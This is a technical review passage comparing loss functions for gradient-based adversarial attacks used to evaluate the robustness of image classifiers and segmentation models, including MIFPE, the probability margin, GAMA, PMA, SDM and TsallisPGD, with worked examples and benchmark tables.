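Saturation cannot explain the 34 points that rescaling gained, because this network is underconfident. In the same tests, accuracy was 47.78 percent under the margin loss and 21.33 percent under DLR. An attack can increase cross-entropy or the margin loss, but not DLR, by shrinking all the logits together, so the attacks using those two losses may have used their steps to do that. The published code for Jitter differentiates through the divisor that rescales the logits, so shrinking them does not increase its loss.

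Jitter beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on all 19 networks. Its lead over the next best loss was 13.8 points on Jin and Rinard's network, 2.3 on one other, and less than 1.4 on the rest, with a median of about 0.5. This comparison changed noise, distance and rescaling together, so it doesn't show how much rescaling alone gains on a typical network.

### Replacing logits with cosines

A network's last layer usually computes the logit of class k as W_k · h + b_k, where h is the list of features from the layer before, W_k is the class's weight vector and b_k is a constant. Scale-Invariant PGD, by Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, drops the constant and divides by the lengths of both vectors:

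L = −log softmax(s · cos θ)_y, with cos θ_k = W_k · h / (‖W_k‖ ‖h‖).

The scale s is 15. This isn't strictly a rescaling of the logits, because each class has its own divisor ‖W_k‖, which can change the order of the classes. Suppose h has length 10, the true class's weight vector has length 2 and the runner-up's has length 1. If the logits are 10 and 6, with no constant terms, the cosines are 0.5 and 0.6. The runner-up then ranks first in the loss, although the model still predicts the true class.

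Xu and colleagues use the fact that cosines lie between −1 and 1 to prove that the gradient of their loss cannot vanish, but the proof leaves out the scale s. With s = 15, the logit gap can in principle reach 30. That is enough for the true class's probability to round to one in 32-bit arithmetic, though the rounding would take a cosine difference above 1.1. They chose 15 from an experiment on training defenses, where the aim was a robust network rather than a strong attack.

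They attacked seven adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255. In single runs, robust accuracy with the cosine loss was 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with cross-entropy, 1.9 to 3.3 lower than with DLR and 0.2 to 1.2 lower than with the margin loss. With five restarts, the cosine loss's lead over the margin loss was at most 0.9 points.

The cosine loss fails on networks that were trained with it. Xu and colleagues added a cosine term to the TRADES defense and raised the scale in that term from 10 to 60. Robust accuracy rose from 53.34 to 58.47 percent under their own attack, but fell from 53.21 to 52.20 percent under PGD with the margin loss and from 50.05 to 49.06 percent under AutoAttack. An evaluator using only the cosine loss would have reported a gain of about five points, although the change made the network slightly less robust.

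### Dividing by the logit gap

*Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* (Yu and Xu, 2023) proposed MIFPE, short for "minimize the impact of floating-point errors". It multiplies the logits by c = T/Δ, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits and T = 1. The top two logits are then always one unit apart, and adding a constant to all the logits still has no effect. In the running example, Δ is 4 and the logits become (2.5, 1.5, 1, 0.5).

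The program treats c as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise a two-class model would have no gradient, because the gap divided by itself is always one. But treating c as a constant means that the computed gradient is not that of the loss value the program prints. For a correctly classified image, that value falls as the attack makes progress. It is 0.55 at the logits (10, 6, 4, 2) and 0.32 at (6, 5.8, 5, 4), where the model is much closer to an error. Auto-PGD uses the loss value to set its step size and to choose the best image so far, so an evaluator who combines it with this loss should track the margin instead.

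Treating c as a constant also leaves part of the scale problem unsolved. Multiplying a model's logits by the same number on every image doesn't change the loss, but a step that shrinks all the logits of one image by 10 percent still counts as progress, as it does with the margin loss.

The division changes how the gradient weights the wrong classes. The table gives the shares of the runner-up, third and fourth classes at the same two sets of logits.

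| Loss | Logits (10, 6, 4, 2) | Logits (6, 5.8, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.10 |
| MIFPE | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| Margin loss | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

MIFPE spreads its weight across the wrong classes while none is close, and concentrates on the runner-up once the gap is small compared with the distance to the other classes. Cross-entropy does the opposite in this example. An attack that targets several classes early and one class late seems sensible, but Yu and Xu chose the division to reduce rounding error, not to produce this behaviour.

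### The scale with the smallest rounding error

T = 1 came from experiments. Yu derived a value from theory and called the result T-MIFPE. The derivation ranks the classes by logit and regroups the cross-entropy gradient for a correctly classified image:

∇CE(cz) = c(1 − p_1) ∇(z_2 − z_1) + c(1 − p_1 − p_2) ∇(z_3 − z_2) + …

The probabilities here come from the rescaled logits. The first term is the margin's gradient with a weight in front, and it is the part that closes the gap. If arithmetic introduces an error of at most ε, the relative error of this term is at most

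ε / ( c(1 − p_1) · |∇(z_2 − z_1)| ).

The attacker can only change c, so the best scale maximizes c(1 − p_1). The true class still has the largest logit, so p_1 = p_y, and this is the same as maximizing t(1 − p_y), where t = cΔ is the rescaled gap. The product is small when t is small, and it also shrinks when t is large because the model then looks certain and 1 − p_y approaches zero.

With two classes, 1 − p_y is 1/(1 + exp(t)). Setting the derivative of t/(1 + exp(t)) to zero gives

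t = 1 + exp(−t),

and the solution is t ≈ 1.28. Yu's general formula is

t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S),

where B is the sum of exp(c(z_j − z_1)) over all classes and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_1. For two classes it reduces to the equation above, so the two results agree. But B and S themselves depend on t. The formula is an equation to solve, not a value to read off, although Yu describes the function behind it as linear in t. Evaluating it once at t = 1 gives 1.37 in the two-class case. For the running example the exact optimum is about 1.19, and for ten classes with all nine wrong ones tied it is about 2.1.

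The product changes very little near its optimum. For two classes it is 0.278 at t = 1.28 and 0.269 at t = 1, so MIFPE's choice of t = 1 raises the error bound by only 3.5 percent. With unscaled logits and a gap of 4, the product is 0.072 and the bound is nearly four times its value at the optimum.

Floating-point numbers mostly keep a fixed relative precision, but the argument treats ε as a fixed amount, whatever the size of the number being rounded. Multiplying a gradient by a small c loses almost no accuracy unless the result comes close to the smallest number the format can hold, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in 16 bits and 10⁻⁴⁵ in 32 bits. The subtraction 1 − p_y leaves an absolute error, but its relative size keeps shrinking as t falls, so if this were the only error, the smallest possible t would be best. The optimum near 1.28 is a reasonable guide in 16-bit arithmetic, but in 32 bits rounding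 gives little reason to prefer it to 0.5.

### Before and after the attack succeeds

Yu repeats the analysis for four cases, and the attack recomputes t at every step according to the case that applies.

| Attack | Before success | After success |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | Maximize t(1 − p_y), optimum in the middle | Make t as large as underflow allows |
| Targeted | Make t as large as underflow allows | Maximize t(1 − p_target), optimum in the middle |

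When a larger t is always better, Yu sets t to λΔ/(z_1 − z_j), but never below 1. Here j is the target class in a targeted attack and the true class in an untargeted one, and λ is the underflow limit, about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic. This choice removes what distinguished the method from the margin loss. If the target in the running example is the third class, t is 69 and the runner-up's rescaled logit is 69 below the true class's. The runner-up's weight is then about 10⁻³⁰, so the gradient is the target's logit gradient minus the true class's, as in the targeted margin loss. Yu tested only untargeted attacks, so there is no evidence on whether this choice helps.

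### How much the rescaled losses gain

Yu and Xu compared MIFPE with cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on 40 networks, using 100 steps of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. MIFPE was stronger than all three on every network. The table shows robust accuracy for six CIFAR-10 networks under an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. Its last column gives each network's lowest figure on RobustBench, from attacks with at least 4,900 steps. The T-MIFPE figures come from Yu's later paper.

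| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | T-MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atzmon and colleagues' network | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.06 | 40.12 | 39.77 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43 | 55.35 | 56.21 | 53.85 | not tested | 53.74 |
| Adversarial training, stopped early | 56.85 | 55.22 | 55.97 | 53.62 | 53.66 | 53.42 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.22 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
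| Fast adversarial training | 45.75 | 45.81 | 46.89 | 43.57 | 43.57 | 43.21 |
| Largest network, extra data | 67.96 | 66.70 | 66.78 | 65.96 | 65.95 | 65.87 |

Across the 19 CIFAR-10 networks with this budget, MIFPE came within 0.6 points of the best known result. On all but Atzmon and colleagues' network, it beat cross-entropy by 0.9 to 7.6 points and the margin loss by 0.4 to 2.2. Its gain over the margin loss was 1.0 to 1.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 to 2.6 on ImageNet, but less than 0.9 under a Euclidean budget. On TRADES, it beat the margin loss by about 0.8 points even without momentum or a shrinking step size.

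Using the theoretically optimal scale added almost nothing, as the flatness of the optimum would suggest. On 30 networks, T-MIFPE was never more than 0.2 points stronger than MIFPE, and it was slightly weaker on both ImageNet networks. Yu's paper states a different step-size schedule from the 2023 paper, but its figures for cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR match the earlier ones to two decimals. They may come from the earlier runs, so the comparison with these older losses needs care.

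### Rounding error or class weights?

Yu and Xu attribute MIFPE's advantage mainly to smaller rounding errors, but it could also come from better weights on the wrong classes. The running example showed that rescaling changes those weights even in exact arithmetic. *Investigating Top-$k$ White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) treats the margin loss as a special case of cross-entropy with rescaled logits. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) shows that dividing the logits by a large number turns targeted cross-entropy into a loss that simply raises the target's logit.

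Running the same attacks in 64-bit arithmetic, where rounding errors are about 500 million times smaller than in 32-bit, would test whether rounding or the class weights make cross-entropy weak. The gap between cross-entropy and MIFPE should close if rounding is the cause and remain if the class weights are.

Yu and Xu came close to running this test on the TRADES network. They ran PGD on plain cross-entropy and on cross-entropy with the rescaled gap fixed at various values of T, each in 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. Robust accuracy under plain cross-entropy was almost the same in all three formats, and the curves over T had the same shape except for the value of T at which underflow stopped the attack. They conclude that higher precision is not a remedy, but the more natural reading is that rounding was not the problem on this network. If so, MIFPE's 2-point gain over cross-entropy must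 come almost entirely from the class weights.

Results on the other networks support this. Yu and Xu measured logit gaps in the thousands on Atzmon and colleagues' network, below 10 on TRADES, and below 1 on the network with hypersphere embedding, a method that trains on cosines instead of ordinary logits. Only the first network saturates. MIFPE gained 39 points over cross-entropy on that network, but only 0.01 over the margin loss. On the hypersphere network, where saturation is impossible, it still gained 7.6 points over cross-entropy and 1.5 over the margin loss. With gaps that small, plain cross-entropy weights all the wrong classes almost equally, and the division corrects this.

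Yu and Xu offer further evidence for the rounding explanation. On TRADES, failed cross-entropy attacks bring the logit gap close to zero within a few steps and then get stuck, while MIFPE moves the same images across the boundary. They suggest that rounding errors grow near the boundary. But at a gap of 0.2, the true class's probability is far from one, and 32-bit arithmetic computes the weights almost exactly. A simpler explanation is that cross-entropy can still put more than a third of its weight on classes other than the runner-up near the boundary, as the table of shares shows.

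Even 64 bits would not be enough for Atzmon and colleagues' network, whose gaps far exceed the 64-bit underflow limit of about 744. An evaluator can avoid the problem in ordinary precision with the loss

L = log( Σ exp(z_i) ) − z_y,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes only. This equals log((1 − p_y)/p_y), so its gradient has the same direction as cross-entropy's in exact arithmetic. Standard software subtracts the largest logit in the sum before taking exponentials, so the runner-up's weight can't underflow. Any advantage that MIFPE has over this loss comes from its class weights. None of these papers reports the comparison.

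## Is it better to compare probabilities than logits?

Rescaled cross-entropy keeps every class in the loss, but someone has to choose the scale. Another way to keep every class is to compare the two leading classes by their softmax probabilities instead of their logits. The probability margin loss is

L = p_r − p_y,

where p_y is the true class's probability and p_r the runner-up's. In the running example it is 0.018 − 0.979 = −0.96. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so the probability margin is positive on the same images as the logit margin, namely the misclassified ones. What differs is the path along which each loss sends PGD.

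### The same two gradients, weighted differently

Xie and colleagues relate both margins to cross-entropy. Untargeted cross-entropy is −log p_y. The targeted version, log p_r, rises as the runner-up gains probability. Their sum is the logit margin, because the denominator of the softmax cancels:

log p_r − log p_y = z_r − z_y.

The probability margin's gradient combines the same two gradients with unequal weights:

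∇L = p_y ∇(−log p_y) + p_r ∇(log p_r).

In the running example the weights are 0.979 and 0.018, but the two terms contribute about equally. Untargeted cross-entropy has the larger weight, but its gradient is very small when the model is confident.

Collecting the terms for each logit gives the weight p_i(p_y − p_r) for a wrong class i other than the runner-up, and p_r(1 + p_y − p_r) for the runner-up. The runner-up's weight relative to any other wrong class is therefore 1 + 1/(p_y − p_r) times what it is under cross-entropy. This factor is about 2 for a very confident model and grows without limit as p_r approaches p_y. The table gives the shares of the runner-up, third and fourth classes.

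| Loss | Logits (10, 6, 4, 2) | Logits (6, 5.8, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.62, 0.28, 0.10 |
| Probability margin | 0.93, 0.06, 0.01 | 0.96, 0.03, 0.01 |
| Logit margin | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |

The difference is larger when there are many classes. Suppose a 1,000-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.60, the runner-up 0.05 and the other classes 0.35 in total. The runner-up gets 29 percent of the upward push on the logits under the probability margin and 13 percent under cross-entropy, so both losses still push many classes up. Once the attack has brought the true class down to 0.30 and the runner-up up to 0.25, the runner-up gets 92 percent under the probability margin but only 36 percent under cross-entropy. The probability margin therefore pushes up many classes early in the attack and mostly the runner-up later, much as MIFPE does, without anyone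 having to choose a scale.

### Saturation comes back

Both terms of the gradient shrink as p_y approaches one, because the first contains 1 − p_y and the second is multiplied by p_r, which can't exceed 1 − p_y. With the running example's logits multiplied by 10, the exact weights are about −8 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the true class and 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ on the runner-up. In standard 32-bit code, the true-class weight rounds to zero and the runner-up weight does not, so the probability margin fails in the same two stages as cross-entropy and at the same logit gaps.

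Carlini and Wagner's objective f2, which performed very badly in their tests, is the targeted version of this loss. But PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so it performs worse only once rounding destroys those signs.

Very small logits, by contrast, cause few problems for the probability margin. If we divide the running example's logits by 10, the runner-up's share drops to 40 percent under cross-entropy but is still 86 percent under the probability margin. We should therefore expect the probability margin to do badly on very confident networks and well on adversarially trained ones, which usually have modest logit gaps.

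### Adding a term that fades out

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, used the probability margin with PGD several years before Xie and colleagues. Their Guided Adversarial Margin Attack, GAMA, maximizes

L = p_r − p_y + λ ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖²,

where p(x) and p(x′) are the lists of class probabilities for the original image and the attacked one. The weight λ falls linearly to zero during the attack, so the last steps maximize the plain probability margin. The idea comes from graduated optimization, which first climbs a smoothed version of a function and then gradually restores the original.

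The extra term's gradient weights each class's probability gradient by how far that probability has already moved:

2λ Σ (p_k(x′) − p_k(x)) ∇p_k(x′).

Suppose the original probabilities are (0.70, 0.18, 0.07, 0.05) and the attack has reached (0.62, 0.18, 0.15, 0.05). The margin alone targets the second class. With λ = 25, a value that Sriramanan and colleagues use in one of their plots, the extra term adds a weight of +4 on the third class's probability, compared with the margin's weight of +1 on the second. The attack then favors the third class, whose probability has already begun to rise. Sriramanan and colleagues compare this effect to momentum.

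GAMA's extra term rewards any change in the probabilities, including a rise in the true class's probability. If a step raises that probability more than 0.02 above its original value, then with λ = 25 the extra term outweighs the margin and pushes the probability up further, though the fading weight limits this effect. The term also has no gradient at the original image, where the probabilities have not yet changed. GAMA therefore starts from noise that shifts every pixel value up or down by the full budget, so the term has a gradient from the first step.

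A single 100-step run of GAMA on ten CIFAR-10 defenses, with a budget of 8/255, left 1.7 to 4.6 points less robust accuracy than Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 0.9 to 3.1 points less than Auto-PGD on DLR. It also beat the FAB attack by 0.3 to 1.1 points in about a sixth of the time. One of the ten defenses came from GAMA's developers. On a second set of 13 defended networks, GAMA came within 0.8 points of AutoAttack. One of these was a ResNet-18 trained with the developers' own single-step defense, which uses the same extra term as GAMA. On that network, PGD on cross-entropy left 53.08 percent robust accuracy after 500 steps, and GAMA left 47.76 percent.

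These comparisons change the loss, the fading extra term and the starting noise together. Sriramanan and colleagues also varied each separately on the TRADES network. A margin between probabilities gave a stronger attack than a margin between logits, and the extra term and the starting noise each made the attack stronger at 100 steps.

### The Probability Margin Attack

The Probability Margin Attack (PMA) replaces GAMA's extra term with the two-stage scheme of the Margin Decomposition attack. It maximizes either p_r or −p_y alone for the first 25 of its 100 steps, then maximizes their sum. In the algorithm as Xie and colleagues print it, a single run starts with −p_y. The gradient of −p_y is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y, so PGD takes the same steps for both. A single run is therefore equivalent to 25 steps of cross-entropy followed by 75 of the probability margin.

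Before testing the full attack, Xie and colleagues compared losses under plain PGD and Auto-PGD on the same 29 RobustBench models as before. The table gives the mean robust accuracy for each dataset, calculated from the models' individual results.

| Models and attack | Cross-entropy | DLR | Logit margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10), PGD | 70.55 | 68.64 | 68.58 | 68.26 |
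| CIFAR-10 (10), Auto-PGD | 70.40 | 68.54 | 68.39 | 68.16 |
| CIFAR-100 (8), PGD | 41.14 | 38.36 | 38.21 | 37.74 |
| CIFAR-100 (8), Auto-PGD | 41.08 | 38.28 | 38.15 | 37.63 |
| ImageNet (11), PGD | 56.66 | 56.25 | 55.63 | 54.28 |
| ImageNet (11), Auto-PGD | 56.36 | 56.07 | 55.61 | 54.24 |

The probability margin was the strongest of the four losses on every model under both attacks. It beat the logit margin by about 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on ImageNet, which fits the idea that early exploration matters more with more classes. Changing the balance between p_r and p_y had little effect. When Xie and colleagues multiplied p_r by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, robust accuracy under PGD changed by less than 0.6 points on six models.

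The four-way comparison leaves out MIFPE, the strongest competitor. In the paper's other results, PGD on MIFPE left 0.3 to 0.8 points less robust accuracy than PGD on the probability margin on 28 of the 29 models. The exception was an ImageNet model that mixes the outputs of two classifiers, where MIFPE left 3.3 points more. So the probability margin improves on the logit margin, but its implicit weighting of the classes is usually a little worse than the one MIFPE gets by dividing by the logit gap.

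The two-stage scheme narrows the difference between the probability and logit margins. With the same 100 steps, PMA left lower robust accuracy than Margin Decomposition on all 29 models, but the average difference was only 0.1 points on CIFAR and 0.3 points on ImageNet. A better starting point can therefore provide much of the improvement that the probability margin brings to plain PGD.

PMA alone came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on every model and was slightly stronger on two. On one ImageNet model it took 718 seconds, while AutoAttack took 22,328. Xie and colleagues then looked for the best attack to combine with PMA and chose Auto-PGD, run once for each of nine wrong classes. The combination, PMA+, was stronger than AutoAttack on all 29 models, by 0.02 to 0.15 points, and took about a quarter of the time. On the CIFAR-10 models, adding 16 attacks to PMA lowered robust accuracy to 0.99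 points below AutoAttack's figure on one mixed model and at most 0.18 points below it on the others.

Because PMA is fast, they could also use it to test models on a million images. They started from a collection of captioned web images, removed broken links and images without content, and kept the million images whose position among their neighbors in an image-embedding space was closest to typical. These images have no ImageNet labels, so an attack counts as successful if it changes the model's own prediction. By this measure, the five top-ranked ImageNet models scored above 59 percent on the ImageNet test images and below 19 percent on the web images.

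The number of images can't be the cause of this gap, although Xie and colleagues present it as one between small-scale and large-scale evaluation. AutoAttack on a random 10,000 of the web images left 16 to 18 percent robust accuracy, about the same as PMA on the full set. Many web images probably show none of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and a prediction that was a guess is easy to change. The comparison between losses is more informative. On the web images, PMA left robust accuracy 3.6 to 11.9 points lower than PGD on cross-entropy did. On this evidence, PGD on cross-entropy is a poor choice for a quick large test.

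### Sequential Difference Maximization

The newest attack that uses the probability margin, Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM), maximizes it in stages. Liu, Hu and colleagues describe the attack in *SDM*, a May 2026 preprint that the machine learning conference ICML also lists. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (2025) is an earlier version with the same structure of cycles, stages and steps.

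Liu and colleagues begin with an example in which cross-entropy fails on a ten-class model. They attacked one image in two ways, both with a budget of 8/255.

| | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| True class's probability | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Highest wrong-class probability | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Probability margin | −0.100 | 0.227 |
| Result | Fails | Succeeds |

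Both cross-entropy values lie between log 2 and log 10, where the loss doesn't determine whether the model is wrong. This example comes from an actual attack on a network, whereas the earlier counterexamples were constructed.

To measure how often this happens, Liu and colleagues trained six CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary adversarial training and attacked them with PGD on cross-entropy and, for comparison, with C&W, FAB and Jitter. On each of the three networks for which they report counts, PGD failed on 173 to 215 images on which another attack succeeded. Over all six networks, they report a rate of 1.5 to 3 percent. On these images, PGD's final cross-entropy was on average 0.10 to 0.20 higher than that of the successful attack. Their own attack failed on 16 to 20 of these images.

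They report only average differences in loss, so some of these images may be ordinary failures in which PGD got stuck at a low loss. The rate also depends on the comparison attacks, because an image doesn't count if all of them fail on it.

#### What each stage maximizes

SDM runs one or more cycles of five stages. With 100 steps, it runs two cycles, with ten steps per stage. Each stage continues from where the last one stopped. The loss in the first stage is −p_y, so PGD again takes the same steps as with cross-entropy. As long as the model is still correct, the loss in stage n, for n from 2 to 5, is

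L_n = (p_r − p_y) / (p_r − p_(n)),

where p_(n) is the n-th largest of all the probabilities. The authors add 10⁻¹⁰ to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.

On a correctly classified image, the second-largest probability belongs to the runner-up class. The denominator in stage 2 is then the added constant, and the loss is the probability margin multiplied by ten billion. This factor doesn't affect PGD, so stage 2 attacks the probability margin. SDM and a single run of PMA therefore both begin with cross-entropy followed by the probability margin.

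In stages 3 to 5, the loss also rises as the runner-up's lead over the n-th class grows, much as with DLR. The softmax denominator cancels in this ratio, so the loss depends on only three logits. In the running example, the stage 3 weights are −0.87 on the true class, 1 on the runner-up, −0.13 on the third class and 0 on the fourth. DLR's are −0.33, 1, −0.67 and 0, so SDM puts less weight on the third class here. If the runner-up and the third class are nearly tied, the true class's weight falls toward zero in both losses.

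After the attack succeeds, the denominator changes to a maximum value minus (p_r − p_(n)), so that the loss still rises as the runner-up pulls ahead of the n-th class. The maximum presumably runs over all the images in a batch, in which case an image's loss depends on which other images are attacked with it.

The later stages seem to help when the attack has few steps. With only ten steps, five stages of two steps fooled a MART-trained ResNet-34 on 52.78 percent of images, while two stages of five steps fooled it on 48.22 percent. With 20 or more steps, the way Liu and colleagues divided them changed the average result by less than 0.2 points. They chose the division on networks that also appear in their main comparison, but differences that small can't explain the attack's lead.

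#### How much of the lead is new

The next table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images on which each attack fooled ResNet-34 networks with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Auto-PGD ran 50 steps from each of ten starting points, and the other attacks ran 500 steps. The first column is standard adversarial training, and the others are published variants of it.

| Attack | Standard | MART | HAT | LOAT |
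|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 56.55 | 48.47 | 46.91 | 45.10 |
| Auto-PGD | 57.28 | 49.37 | 47.66 | 45.96 |
| C&W (logit margin) | 56.28 | 53.70 | 50.63 | 49.28 |
| SDM | 58.79 | 54.43 | 52.92 | 51.04 |

SDM, which Liu and colleagues call a more advanced generation of gradient attack, leads Auto-PGD by 4.2 points on average. Part of that lead probably comes from replacing cross-entropy, which Auto-PGD almost certainly maximized, since its results follow PGD's so closely. Switching to the logit margin gains 4.3 of the 5.1 points that separate Auto-PGD from SDM on the MART network, and more than half of the difference on HAT and LOAT. The standard network is the only one where the logit margin does worse than Auto-PGD, so the staged losses account for SDM's whole lead there.

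SDM was not tested against PMA or MIFPE, so the tests don't directly show what its stages add to the probability margin. SDM and PMA can be compared indirectly through AutoAttack. On eight CIFAR networks, SDM's average success rate was 0.25 points below AutoAttack's, with 15 to 20 percent of the computation. PMA came about as close to AutoAttack on different models, with a fifth as many steps as SDM.

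SDM also loses its lead at large budgets. On the standard CIFAR-10 network at 16/255, Auto-PGD fooled 92.93 percent of images and SDM fooled 92.63 percent. Auto-PGD also led at 20/255 and 24/255. At these budgets, raising cross-entropy far enough causes an error on almost every image, so it no longer matters that cross-entropy doesn't single out the runner-up class.

#### The odd Euclidean results

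The logit margin performs much worse under a Euclidean (L2) budget of 1.0. On the MART network, the C&W attack fooled 48.60 percent of images, compared with 60.42 percent for PGD and 68.02 percent for SDM. However, Croce and Hein had found the three older losses within 0.8 points of each other under a Euclidean budget. Results on the standard CIFAR-10 network at larger budgets suggest an explanation.

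| Attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 36.51 | 71.12 | 92.24 | 98.70 | 99.87 | 99.99 |
| C&W | 37.94 | 70.26 | 89.11 | 94.27 | 94.73 | 94.74 |
| SDM | 38.17 | 72.64 | 92.59 | 98.72 | 99.85 | 99.98 |

C&W levels off at 94.7 percent, and at 89.0 percent on CIFAR-100. PGD on a margin loss should keep improving as the budget grows, while an attack that tries to keep the change small would level off because it doesn't use the extra room. Liu and colleagues describe C&W as minimizing the perturbation directly, and say they added PGD's projection to keep it within the budget. The most likely explanation is that their Euclidean C&W still contains the original distance term, which pulls the image back toward its starting point.

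A fixed weight on the loss would also explain why the shortfall against PGD is under 1 point on the standard network but 12 points on MART, because the right weight depends on the size of a model's logits. These Euclidean results are therefore weak evidence about how well the logit margin works as a loss for PGD, and they don't show how much of SDM's Euclidean lead a properly run margin attack would match.

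### When one image has thousands of predictions

The gradient of −p_y is the gradient of cross-entropy multiplied by p_y. This factor makes no difference to PGD when a model makes one prediction per image, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The attacker has to change thousands of predictions with one perturbation, and the usual loss averages cross-entropy over all the pixels. PGD takes the sign after adding up the pixels' gradients, so a factor that differs from pixel to pixel does change the step.

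*TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) explains that cross-entropy is an inefficient loss for attacking per-pixel labels because its gradient with respect to a pixel's logits is largest where the true class's probability is already near zero. Suppose the model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 at one pixel, which it labels correctly, and 0.01 at another, which it mislabels. The gradients on the true-class logits have magnitudes 0.1 and 0.99, so the attack gives about ten times as much weight to the pixel that is already mislabelled. The loss also has no upper limit, so it can keep rising while the number of wrong pixels stays the same.

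Their replacement is the Tsallis cross-entropy, a family of losses with one parameter q:

L_q = (1 − p_y^(1−q)) / (1 − q).

As q approaches 1, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At q = 0 it is 1 − p_y, which has the same gradient as SDM's first stage. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^(1−q), a factor that is tiny when q is below 1 and the pixel's true class has almost no probability. With q = 0, the weights in the example become 0.09 for the correct pixel and 0.0099 for the mislabeled one, so the correct pixel now gets nine times as much weight.

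Very confident pixels also get little weight, because the cross-entropy gradient vanishes there. In between, a lower bound on the gradient's length peaks at

p_y = (1 − q) / (2 − q).

The peak is at 0.5 for q = 0 and at 0.75 for q = −2, so lowering q aims the attack at pixels that the model labels more confidently.

Matyasko and colleagues first ran attacks with q fixed. On a robust model for PASCAL VOC, a dataset of everyday photographs, an attack with a budget of 12/255 left 52.4 percent of pixels correctly classified with q = 1 and 31.5 percent with q = −1. No single value was best in every setting. On PASCAL VOC and on ADE20K, another collection of labeled scenes, the best q fell from 0.5 to −1 as the budget grew from 4/255 to 12/255. This makes sense if a larger budget lets the attack flip more confident pixels. The pattern did not hold on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes.

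They therefore let q rise steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, a schedule they chose from six candidates using separate validation images. They compared this attack, TsallisPGD, with five others in 21 combinations of model, dataset and budget, giving each attack 300 steps and Auto-PGD's step-size rule. They ranked the attacks by how low each one brought pixel accuracy. TsallisPGD had the best average rank (1.38) and plain cross-entropy the worst (5.95).

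Most of the gain comes from no longer focusing the attack on pixels the model already gets wrong, and simpler fixes also do this. Masked cross-entropy, which bounds the gradient on those pixels, left 31.5 percent of pixels correct on the same VOC model at 12/255, against 30.7 for TsallisPGD and 53.1 for plain cross-entropy. On the robust Cityscapes model at 1/255, masked cross-entropy was stronger than TsallisPGD, leaving 2.7 percent correct against 4.1. None of the six attacks used a margin between the runner-up and the true class, so it remains unknown whether the probability margin's advantage on single-label ImageNet models carries over to segmentation.

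## Should the attack aim at one wrong class or at any?

An untargeted loss lets the attack move toward whichever wrong class has the score that is easiest to raise at each step. A targeted loss measures only progress toward one wrong class t, chosen in advance. An evaluator can use a targeted loss and still count any wrong prediction as a success. The usual procedure is to run the attack several times, each with a different t, and count the image as broken if any run causes an error.

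### The targeted form of each loss

The table gives the four main losses in targeted form and their values on the running example, where the logits are (10, 6, 4, 2) and the first class is the true one.

| Targeted loss | Formula | Toward the second class | Toward the third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | log p_t | −4.02 | −6.02 |
| Margin | z_t − z_y | −4 | −6 |
| DLR | (z_t − z_y) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2) | −0.57 | −0.86 |
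| Probability margin | p_t − p_y | −0.961 | −0.977 |

Carlini and Wagner's targeted margin subtracts the highest logit other than the target's, while the version here subtracts the true class's logit. The two are equal as long as the model classifies the image correctly, so if any error counts as success, they can differ only after the attack has succeeded.

Targeted DLR needs a different denominator from the untargeted loss, which divides by z_(1) − z_(3). With that denominator, if the target is the class with the third-largest logit, the numerator is the same difference with its sign reversed, so the loss stays at −1 and has no gradient. Croce and Hein therefore replace z_(3) with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, which in the example gives 10 − (4 + 2)/2 = 7. This restricts targeted DLR to models with at least four classes.

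The next table shows how each loss weights the logits when the target is the third class. Each row is scaled so that the positive weights sum to one, up to rounding.

| Targeted loss | True class | Second class | Third class (target) | Fourth class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −0.98 | −0.02 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Margin | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DLR | −0.25 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Probability margin | −1 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

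Lee and Chandrakasan's attack, which targets the runner-up class, showed that targeted cross-entropy doesn't saturate on a confident model. But the loss lowers the logit of every class except the target in proportion to that class's probability, which becomes a drawback later in the attack, when another wrong class may be about to overtake the true one. With logits of (6, 5.8, 5, 4) and the third class as target, 42 percent of the downward push falls on the runner-up, which is only 0.2 behind the true class.

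The targeted probability margin does little to favor its target while the model is confident. Most of its gradient comes from lowering p_y, as ordinary cross-entropy does, so 77 percent of the upward push goes to the second class even though the target is the third.

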